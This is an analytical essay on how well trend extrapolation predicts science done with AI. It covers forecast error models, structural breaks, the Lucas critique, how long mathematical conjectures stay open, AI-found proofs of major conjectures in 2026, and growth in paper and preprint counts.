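# How Far Past Research Trends Predict Science Done with AI

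## What trend extrapolation assumes and how a structural break defeats it

Forecasts of scientific research usually start from past results, such as how many papers appeared each year, how many new drugs regulators approved, or how long mathematicians took to settle a conjecture. The forecaster calculates how fast such a measure has been changing and assumes that rate will continue, a method called trend extrapolation. It needs little more than the data, and many measures of research and technology have changed at fairly steady rates for decades.

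Forecasters who extrapolate research trends rely on long records from a period when people did the research and machines helped. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out some research tasks themselves. This is changing the process that produced the records, so some of the old trends may not continue.

A forecaster can extrapolate trends in research output, cost or complexity. An output trend counts what research produces in a year, such as papers, proofs or drugs. A cost trend tracks the effort or money behind each advance, often through research productivity, the number of advances per unit of effort. A complexity trend tracks what a single project demands of its researchers, such as team size or years of training. Output equals effort times research productivity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict technological change, cites an estimate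 that research productivity halves every 13 years. At that rate, effort must grow about 5.5% a year just to keep output level. A smooth output trend can therefore coexist with a steadily worsening cost trend, but only while effort grows fast enough to offset the fall in productivity.

### The straight line on a log scale

Take an imaginary field that publishes 100 papers this year and has grown 5% a year for two decades. On an ordinary chart its record curves upward, because 5% of a larger number is a larger step. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, the same record is a straight line. If p(t) is the quantity in year t and μ is its growth rate, then

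p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

and taking logarithms of both sides, with y for log p, gives

y(t) = y(0) + μt

which is a line with slope μ. The forecaster estimates the slope from past data and extends the line. At 5% a year the slope is 0.049, the field doubles in about 14 years, and the forecast for five years from now is 100 × 1.05⁵, or 127.6 papers.

*AI in 2030*, a set of projections by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, gives the usual explanation for constant percentage growth, which is that the yearly increase is proportional to what already exists. This is plausible for research, where results suggest further results and today's scientists train the next ones. The report says forecasters should see how a quantity has grown, investigate the causes, and assume that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it should not. It lists substantial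 automation of research and development among the credible reasons for a trend to change.

People often extrapolate a trend without explaining why it should continue. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to propose a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, which he later extended to human thought. Fisher and Severini recount that he concluded the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output had been doubling, but Adams had no good account of why thought should follow the same pattern or why the doubling should go on.

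### How fast the forecast error grows

Real series wobble around the line, and a forecaster has to decide what the wobbles mean. One option is to treat each as temporary, so that a bumper year for papers leaves no trace and the series drops back to its old path. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, take the other option in their work on the costs of technologies. Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year's log value equals the previous year's, plus a constant drift μ, plus a random shock n:

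y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here the shocks are permanent. A lucky year raises the starting point for every year after it, and nothing pulls the series back.

A forecast τ years ahead is the latest log value plus τ times the estimated drift. Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel in that average, so the estimate is the last log value minus the first, divided by m. The observations in between affect only the estimate of how noisy the series is.

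The forecast can then go wrong through future shocks or through a bad estimate of the drift. Suppose that the shocks are independent and that each has variance K². Over τ years they contribute τK² to the variance of the forecast error. The drift estimate is off as well, because past shocks pushed it around, and the average of m such shocks has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, and so multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the contributions gives

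error variance ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For short forecasts the τ term dominates, and the typical error (the square root of the variance) grows with the square root of τ. When τ exceeds m, the τ²/m term is larger, and eventually the typical error grows almost in proportion to τ. For a forecast twenty years ahead from ten years of data, the brackets contain 20 + 40, so two-thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the slope. The forecaster also has to estimate K, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated noise, by (m−1)/(m−3). This factor is 1.12 for twenty yearly changes and 2 for five.

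Farmer and Lafond apply the model to solar panels, whose price had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, with yearly noise of about 15%. From 33 yearly changes, they estimate a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The simple formula above would give 1 or 2%. Their estimate is higher because it includes an extra term for shocks that tend to run in the same direction for a while, which make long forecasts more uncertain than independent shocks would.

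### When the process itself changes

The formula covers chance variation within a process that stays the same. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, so that past data no longer describe its future. Suppose the imaginary field has grown 5% a year for twenty years, then grows 12% a year from the day of the forecast. The table compares the forecast with the outcome, and its last column gives one standard deviation of the forecast error under the formula, assuming yearly noise of 3%.

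| Years ahead | Forecast at 5% | Outcome at 12% | Outcome above forecast | Typical error by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 112.0 | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 110.3 | 125.4 | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | 115.8 | 140.5 | 21% | 6% |
| 4 | 121.6 | 157.4 | 29% | 7% |
| 5 | 127.6 | 176.2 | 38% | 8% |

After five years the field is 38% above the forecast, and the gap widens every year. The difference is more than four standard deviations, which should almost never happen under the formula.

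The forecaster would suspect a break after a year or two in a series with as little noise as this one, but more noise can make the same break hard to detect for a very long time. With yearly noise of 15%, as for solar panels, the five-year gap is smaller than one standard deviation. If the forecaster only compares outcomes with the original forecast, the expected gap never reaches two standard deviations, because uncertainty about the old slope makes the forecast less certain as the gap grows.

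Refitting the trend helps, but slowly. Five years after the break, an average over the latest twenty yearly changes includes fifteen at the old rate and five at the new one, so it gives growth of 6.7%, well below the new rate of 12%. Averaging only the latest five changes would already recover the new rate, but it would raise the typical error of the next five-year forecast from 7.5% to 9.5% even if no break had occurred, and by more after accounting for the poorer estimate of the noise. Forecasters must choose between using recent data to adapt to breaks and including older data to reduce the error from noise, without knowing beforehand which problem will be greater.

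Structural breaks harm forecasts more than other faults in a model do. A model can omit half of what drives a series and still forecast about as well as it fitted the past, provided the drivers keep behaving as they did. After a break, the forecasts err in the same direction year after year. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their cost series contain several breaks, but they left them in, so the errors they measure include the effects of typical breaks. This makes their error estimates reasonably reliable for breaks that affect one technology at a time, but much less so for a change that affects many fields at once, which the past record may not contain.

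### Growth breaks and measurement breaks

The 12% in the table could reflect either a growth break or a measurement break. In a growth break, the series still measures the same thing but its rate changes, so the field really has 38% more findings than forecast. In a measurement break, the series stops measuring what it used to measure, as when papers become easier to write. If authors are now spreading the same findings over more papers, the field has exactly as many findings as forecast, and the average paper contains 28% fewer. Because the paper count is the same in both cases, distinguishing them requires a second measure that does not depend on the number of papers, such as a direct count of findings that other groups have confirmed.

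Even without a measurement break, what a unit measures is always changing gradually. Farmer and Lafond call the lack of invariant units a ubiquitous problem in forecasting technological progress. Television sets, for example, have improved so much that a falling price per set understates the progress. Electricity is easier to compare across decades because a kilowatt-hour stays the same, but part of the price of coal and nuclear power now pays for safety and lower pollution. Gradual changes like these bias a trend a little each year, while a measurement break biases it abruptly, and a forecaster may mistake the break for a boom.

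Growth can also break downwards, and forecasters can be slow to accept it. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the government's budget, spent years expecting productivity to return to its old growth rate. According to the OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025), successive forecasts proved too optimistic, and over ten years the office lowered its medium-term assumption from around 2.2% a year to 1¼%. After a decade, productivity growing at the lower rate would be about 9% below where the higher rate would have taken it. *The Missing Link*, from the British economic research institute NIESR, blames the errors largely on expecting a return to the average growth rate without a structural analysis of what was happening to productivity. Harrison Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that the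 office cut its forecast again in November 2025, to 0.7% for 2026 and no more than 1.0% by 2030. This diagnosis is not completely certain, because the OBR also mentions problems with measuring recent data.

### The Lucas critique

The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gives a reason to expect a structural break when policy changes. Economists of the time fitted equations to past data and then used them to simulate new policies, assuming the fitted numbers would stay the same. But those numbers summarise people's decisions about how much to save, invest or produce, which depend on the situation they face. If a new policy changes that situation, people choose differently, and the relation that held in the old data fails.

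His best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose sellers see the price of their own goods at once but learn the general price level only later. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller mistakes part of the rise for extra demand and produces more. Past data will then show output rising with inflation, and the fit may be excellent. But if a government relies on this pattern and chooses permanently higher inflation to raise output, sellers come to expect the inflation and stop mistaking it for demand, so output returns to normal.

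Lucas used a tax credit for business investment to show how much firms' expectations can change a policy's effect. If firms believe that the credit comes and goes, staying off for five years on average and on for one, they rush to invest while it lasts. He calculated that the credit then has roughly four and a half times the effect it has when firms think it permanent. An economist with data from only one of these situations could not predict the effect in the other from those data.

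Lucas granted that the models of his day forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters kept them on track by regularly adjusting the constants in their equations to correct for recent errors. He argued that this success was no evidence about what would follow a change of policy. Likewise, a research trend that has held for forty years may predict next year very well but provide little evidence about a year in which researchers work differently.

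Research trends depend on how researchers work. The number of papers in a field reflects how many people universities hire, which problems those people think are worth a year of their time, and how good a result must be before they write it up. Universities and researchers made these choices when skilled researchers were scarce and took years to train. If software can perform research tasks, the choices may change. A chemist who used to stop at the third-best idea might test the twentieth. A laboratory might spend money on computing that once paid for students. Researchers might write up results too slight to justify a month of writing if the work took only an afternoon. AI that performs research tasks is therefore a candidate for a structural break, but only a candidate, because each of these shifts might turn out to be small and we cannot determine their size from the old data.

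AI can disrupt different kinds of trends in different ways. The meaning of output trends is at risk first, because AI makes papers easier to write. Research productivity trends are vulnerable because researchers have usually measured effort, the denominator, by counting people. If machines do part of the work, advances per scientist can rise sharply while advances per dollar barely change. A complexity trend may go either way, because a team of three with AI might do what used to take twelve people, or the twelve might attempt something harder.

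Lucas wrote about policy and about people who adapt their decisions to it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) makes the wider argument for AI and the economy. It argues that AI may change what a firm is and what labour does, while the models use numbers from before the change. The paper therefore puts more trust in conclusions that depend only on whether a mechanism exists and which way it pushes than in those that depend on fitted magnitudes. By the same reasoning, we can be fairly confident that making papers easier to write will increase the number of papers, but much less confident about how far.

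A faster instrument usually doesn't break a trend, because laboratories have adopted new instruments for as long as the records run, and the slope already includes their contribution. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing falls by more than half each year on average. A biology trend that spans those years already includes the effect of that fall, so a forecaster who adds extra progress for the next sequencing machine counts it twice. Lucas allowed for this in a footnote, where he suggested that a random walk probably describes ordinary technological change well. In the terms used above, a new instrument is usually another shock or part of the drift.

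The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that each technology follows an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off, while the succession of technologies keeps overall progress exponential. Fisher and Severini describe this as the most ambitious attempt to show that a radical transformation is inevitable. On this view, AI is just the next S-curve, and the old trend may already allow for it. But any invention can be counted as another curve after the fact, so the theory offers no way to tell in advance which inventions will leave the slope unchanged. It is more useful to ask what an invention replaces. A better microscope speeds up one step, while people still choose the problem, interpret the image and decide whether to publish. AI that also does those things replaces some of the behaviour that produced the trend. The overall pace may still change little if people keep a bottleneck task, a step that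 limits the whole process when the other steps get faster.

### Deep uncertainty and scenarios

Forecasters who use a random walk accept the model and can calculate how far off it is likely to be. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds something close to this in forecasts of advanced AI, where people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled generalists. In such conditions planners often test their plans against scenarios,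 which are internally consistent accounts of possible futures, instead of relying on a single forecast. The OBR set two scenarios beside its central forecast in March 2025. In one, the recent weakness in productivity was temporary, and productivity in 2029 was 1.3% higher than in the central forecast. In the other, the weakness persisted and productivity was 3.2% lower. A finance minister can check whether a budget would hold up in both without deciding which is more likely.

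## How long mathematical conjectures stay open

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone proposes as true before anyone has proved it. Historians can usually date when a famous conjecture was proposed and when it was eventually proved or disproved. Records of these waiting times go back centuries, and they measure the output of mathematics by problems settled, whereas most records of science count papers. Several forecasters have extrapolated from these times. In 2026, AI settled a number of conjectures that their forecasts had given very little chance of being settled so soon.

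### A half-life of 117 years

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied mathematical conjectures to get a rough idea of how long open theoretical problems in AI might take to solve (Bergal, 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). In 2014 the project collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians had posed and resolved each one, and it updated the list in 2020.

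The project used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Averaging the waits of only the solved conjectures would give too low an answer, because many of the longest waits belong to conjectures that are still open. For each waiting time t at which a conjecture was solved, let n be the number that had stayed open that long and were still under observation, and d the number solved at t. The estimated share still open is the product of the factors (1 − d/n) up to that time.

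Suppose mathematicians have settled three of five conjectures, after 20, 60 and 90 years, and the other two are still open at ages 40 and 100. One of the five is settled at 20 years, which leaves an estimated 80% open. The 40-year-old conjecture drops out of the calculation after age 40, because nobody knows what will happen to it later. One of the remaining three is settled at 60 years, which lowers the estimated share still open to 80% × 2/3, or 53%, and one of the last two is settled at 90 years, which lowers it to 27%. The estimated share first drops below one half at 90 years, while the median wait among the solved conjectures alone is 60 years.

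For the real list, an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits closely:

share still open after t years = 2^(−t/117)

With a half-life of 117 years, any open conjecture has a chance of 1 − 2^(−1/117), or about 0.6%, of being resolved in the next year, and about 6% over the next ten. On an exponential curve, these odds don't depend on how long the conjecture has been open, so one from 1859 is as likely to be resolved next year as one from last week. The curve shows neither the lower odds one might expect for old conjectures because so many people have failed to resolve them, nor the higher odds one might expect because the tools have improved.

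Bergal lists several biases in the data. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, and may remember very recent solutions too well. Conjectures may also become famous because they are especially hard, which would make the typical wait look longer than it is. The data are thin for the last hundred years of the curve. The fit also leaves out the final point, at 750 years, because the share still open there is zero and the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero.

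In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. The problem, which is still open, is whether a computer can quickly solve every question whose answers it can check quickly. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), Hisano and Sornette repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 84 of them open. They found a solution rate of about 1% a year and lowered the estimate to 41%. Even that looks too high on their own model. A steady 1% a year gives 41% for the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But nobody had settled it by 2012, and in an exponential model the years already passed don't affect the chance of a later solution, so the chance for the remaining twelve years was about 11%. Hisano and Sornette say they allowed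 for growth in the number of mathematicians, but that would add little over twelve years.

Hisano and Sornette doubted that their data could support any firm conclusion, because the process behind them kept changing. The number of conjectures had grown about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. This suggests why a constant rate might have worked anyway, since each conjecture gets about the same amount of attention as before if conjectures and mathematicians increase at the same rate. With AI, the attention a conjecture gets no longer depends on the number of mathematicians, because a company can make thousands of attempts at a problem without training any.

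### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in an online database. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. That is between five and six a month, but some of them had been solved years earlier and were only marked as solved in the database during this period.

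The later totals come from *Erdős problems in the AI era*, an online tracker of changes to the database. It listed 352 resolved problems in September 2025 and 576 on 17 October 2026. The net rise of 224 includes 54 problems that were already solved when they entered the database, and it subtracts seven others that lost their solved status or left the list. Excluding these changes, 177 problems were newly marked as resolved, or about 13 a month, which is more than double the earlier pace. The number of unresolved problems still rose slightly, from 640 to 645, because the database kept growing.

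At 0.6% a year, a list of 640 open problems should lose about four a year. Bloom's list was losing more than 60 a year before AI had contributed much, so the AI Impacts curve never fit the Erdős problems. Most of Wikipedia's conjectures became famous because people tried and failed to solve them, whereas Bloom's database also includes questions that hardly anyone had tried. Measuring AI's effect on the Erdős problems therefore requires comparing the database with its own past, and that comparison shows a real but fairly modest acceleration.

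The tracker records only when a problem's status changed, so it cannot show how much AI contributed. Quanta Magazine describes how the early AI solutions came about. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, gave batches of problems to OpenAI's public models. They found that a model made little headway if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier. On 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and students using public models produced most of the new results, even though the companies had stronger models.

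### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of a certain function of complex numbers, apart from a family that is easy to find, all lie on a single line. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof, and it was 17 million lines long. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified it the next day. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut it to 300,000 lines.

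Forecasters had been moving their dates earlier, but much too slowly. In late 2025 the 21 people forecasting it on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, expected a proof in December 2059, according to the page for isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that the Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and stood at 2035 just before the proof. He adds that many users rarely update their forecasts, so those paying attention probably expected a proof before 2035, though nowhere near as early as 2026. The 2025 page also gives a date of June 2035 for a different event, in which an AI working alone settles one of the Millennium Prize Problems and a journal publishes the result.

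Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expected a longer wait. According to a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, he suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement, which would be 16 October. Later accounts disagree about what he meant. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says he thought people and AI might solve the problem by 2050, while The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* says he thought they would not solve it before then. Under either account, his estimate was more than twenty years too late.

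Tao had given a reason in March, in an interview that the newsletter Understanding AI quotes. He said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He may have been right about that and still have misjudged how quickly AI would overcome the difficulty. Alpöge's argument builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of that proof uses calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that step with a long chain of transformations from another part of number theory, and he credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be.

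Forecasters who were not mathematicians did little better. Understanding AI also reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz shows that Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude's estimate was close to the 0.06% that the AI Impacts curve gives for 40 days, based on the historical record alone.

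The Millennium Problems allow a fairer test of the curve than one famous success does, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose all seven in 2000, before anyone knew which would be solved. At 0.6% a year, about one of the seven should have been solved by the end of 2025, and one was, when Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture. For 2026, the curve predicted 0.035 solutions among the remaining six. In September, OpenAI announced a resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which the institute described as "apparently" settled. The Riemann hypothesis was solved in November. The chance of two solutions in one year would be about 1 in 1,900 if the problems were solved independently, but they were not, because AI had become better at all of them at once.

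Some people did forecast this well. By January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 58% chance of yes on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, while the curve of past waiting times would have given about 10%. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won. These forecasts required some view of where AI was going, which the waiting times could not provide. Within a week of the proof, the chance on prediction markets that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

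### Answers that nobody expected

A survival curve counts proofs and disproofs the same way, so it can't predict whether a conjecture will be proved or disproved. Mathematicians have expectations about this, and other research often depends on them. Most had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they were right. The usual expectation was wrong for three other problems that AI settled in 2026.

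The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives more, but its count grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, which is small but enough to beat the scaled grids when n is large enough.

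The old grid works because of the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs at distance one. Number theorists knew these systems well but had not expected them to matter for points on a plane. There was also good evidence for the conjecture, since mathematicians had shown that it holds, in a sense, for most other ways of measuring distance. As recently as April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had judged no single AI result a "world-beating breakthrough". *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon and Bloom, 2026) gives a simplified proof that people have checked.

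Matrix multiplication is a basic operation in computing, and the work it takes grows as a power of the matrices' size. The method taught in schools has an exponent of 3, so doubling the size of two square matrices makes the work eight times as great. Decades of research had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. It cannot go below 2, because a computer must read every entry, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI published a faster method in October and a matching lower bound on 24 November. Together, these put the exponent at exactly 9/4, so doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8. Extrapolating the exponent's fall towards 2 would have correctly predicted a further drop but overestimated its size.

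Computer scientists had relied even more heavily on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, faster methods could exist, but their running time would still grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026 with a machine-checked Lean proof. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. A 2^o(n) running time grows more slowly than any exponential, but an algorithm that fast still leaves P versus NP open. Many papers had shown that other problems were hard if the hypothesis,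 or a stronger version of it, was true. Those results no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard, although some may still be hard for other reasons.

Surprising results attract the most attention, so these three do not show that mathematical expectations are usually wrong. But forecasts based on a field's conjectures should allow for the possibility that a conjecture is false, as well as for errors in predicting when it will be resolved. Proving a widely believed conjecture early mostly speeds up work already under way, while disproving one early can send researchers back to questions they thought they had settled.

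### Easy problems and old proofs

At the start of 2026, the problems AI had solved were largely easy or neglected ones, so its record was weak evidence of how it would do on hard ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a success rate of 1 to 2% in a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, with the successes mostly among the easier ones. In May, a Google DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

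The objection became much weaker in the autumn. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). All were open in August, and he judged them the hardest and most interesting left on his list. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. At the AI Impacts rate, the expected number of solutions over the same period would be about 0.1. The 3% accurately measured one model on a small budget, but it poorly predicted what a company with a stronger model would do within weeks.

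Neglect is harder to dismiss. Even the Riemann hypothesis, despite its fame, had few people working on it, as the title of Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* suggests. Mathematicians avoided it because they thought it was hopeless, which is different from overlooking an obscure question in an old paper. If AI's advantage is partly that it will try problems people avoid, that still changes how mathematics gets done, and past waiting times don't reflect that change.

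If the easy problems were solved first, progress should slow as they run out. The tracker's monthly figures show some sign of this, with 102 problems recorded as newly resolved from September 2025 to March 2026 and 75 from April to mid-October. But the figures vary widely, from 28 in one month to 3 in the next, and they leave out OpenAI's October release because the tracker had recorded no changes for that month. Tao (2026) cautions in *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after huge spending on computing. The curve's assumption of constant odds has failed, and assuming a new constant rate might fail too.

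Old proofs also inflate the counts. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, which he thought was the first fully autonomous one. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. In January a Google DeepMind team reported four new solutions and nine forgotten ones.

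If nine in thirteen of the 177 changes were rediscoveries, about 54 would be new, or roughly four a month. The earlier 111 also included old proofs, but nobody has published how many, so better literature searches could explain much of the apparent doubling. The doubling would then be partly a measurement break, because a problem's status would have started to reflect how well people search as well as how fast they solve problems. Better searching can't explain the unit distance result or Riemann, where there was no old proof to find, so these are much better evidence of a growth break than the totals are.

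### Checking a proof and understanding it

Proofs also suit AI unusually well. Tao notes that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, a computer can check one, finding one needs no laboratory, and much of the relevant literature is already digital. AI companies therefore prioritize mathematics over fields without these advantages. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, it cannot confirm that this statement is the famous problem, so people still have to check that.

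In most sciences, a program can't check a result from its text alone, because the result has to agree with the world. Physics and biology, for example, depend on experiments. Theoretical computer science is more like mathematics, because a program can check its proofs, and it was the next field to see a run of major AI results. The break from past trends in mathematics is therefore a reason to doubt old trends in other fields, but it can't be used to estimate how much faster those fields will move.

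On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems was only ever a proxy for understanding and that the companies' push harms mathematics. The proxy worked well while proofs were scarce, because people usually had to understand a good deal to find one, but a machine can now produce a proof that nobody has read.

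The New Indian Express reports that Tao said mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof. Alpöge himself wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Tao's verdict may not last, since Defector reported within weeks of the announcement that Fields medallists were beginning to understand the argument.

Unlike the more famous AI proof, which mathematicians have so far mostly been trying to decipher, the unit distance proof led to new mathematics by people within weeks. Bloom asked whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes", because number theory turned out to apply to more of geometry than they had suspected. He and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

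The 117-year half-life measures how long it takes for somebody to settle a conjecture, regardless of who understands the answer, so the medallists' objection does not rescue it. The objection does limit what a forecaster can infer from a shorter half-life. Waiting times used to show roughly how fast understanding advanced, but for AI proofs they may not. To track understanding, a forecaster would also need the year in which mathematicians could explain each proof and use its ideas elsewhere. That year is already known to be 2026 for the unit distance problem and is still unknown for the Riemann hypothesis.

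## How many papers are published

Researchers in almost every field publish papers, so paper counts allow a much broader test of extrapolation than conjectures do. Paper counts are also easier to inflate, because authors decide how many papers to write from one piece of work.

The number of papers published each year was growing quickly long before chatbots could write. Hanson and colleagues (2024) counted 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, a rise of 47%. They put the growth at about 5.6% a year, although the two end years alone imply 6.6%. Reviewer3, a company that sells automated reviews of papers, uses these figures as a baseline in *The Acceleration of Scientific Publishing* (2026). It repeated the count with OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and found that the yearly total rose from 1.51 million in 2000 to 7.23 million in 2025. The fitted growth rate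 is 6.4% a year, which doubles the total about every 11 years.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The number of articles in OpenAlex grew by an average of 6.8% a year from 2016 to 2022. The table extends that growth rate forward from the 2022 total.

| Year | Articles (millions) | Growth in the year | Forecast at 6.8% (millions) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.11 | 7.1% | 6.09 | +0.3% |
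| 2024 | 6.46 | 5.8% | 6.50 | −0.6% |
| 2025 | 7.23 | 11.9% | 6.95 | +4.1% |

The old trend predicted the total to within 1% for two years. Growth in 2025 was then the fastest since 2002, but this is weak evidence that the trend has broken. Even if the yearly noise were only 2%, Farmer and Lafond's formula would give a typical error of about 4% for a three-year forecast based on six yearly changes. The forecast also starts low, because growth in 2022, its starting year, was only 3.8%. The 2025 total is just 1% above a forecast that starts from 2021 and uses the same 6.8% growth rate.

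Changes in what the database covers could also produce a gap this small. OpenAlex has twice as many articles for 2016 as Hanson and colleagues counted. Reviewer3 included every article with a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register, so a journal that starts registering DOIs raises the total even if nobody writes more. Indonesia's count grew more than thirteenfold between 2015 and 2025, and some of this growth probably came from journals entering the record. Research also expanded for reasons unrelated to chatbots. China accounts for more than a fifth of the world's increase over that decade, and it had already overtaken the United States by 2022.

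### The surge in preprints

Breaks in the trend should show up earlier in preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. The largest preprint server, arXiv, mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, which is growth of 9.6% a year. At that rate, it would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. It received 40,363, or 63% more.

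Most of the excess is very recent. The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives 26,646 arXiv submissions for September 2025, so submissions grew 30% in the year to that month and 51% in the following year. In October 2026 arXiv set another record with 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

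Single months can mislead, so Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, fitted a trend to monthly submissions from January 2018 until ChatGPT's release and extended it to August 2026. Submissions from January to August 2026 were 36.8% above that trend. Any reasonable baseline shows a break, but its size is uncertain because it depends heavily on where the trend begins. Mathematics submissions were also 36.8% above their own trend when the fit started in 2018, but 62.1% above it when the fit started in 2020.

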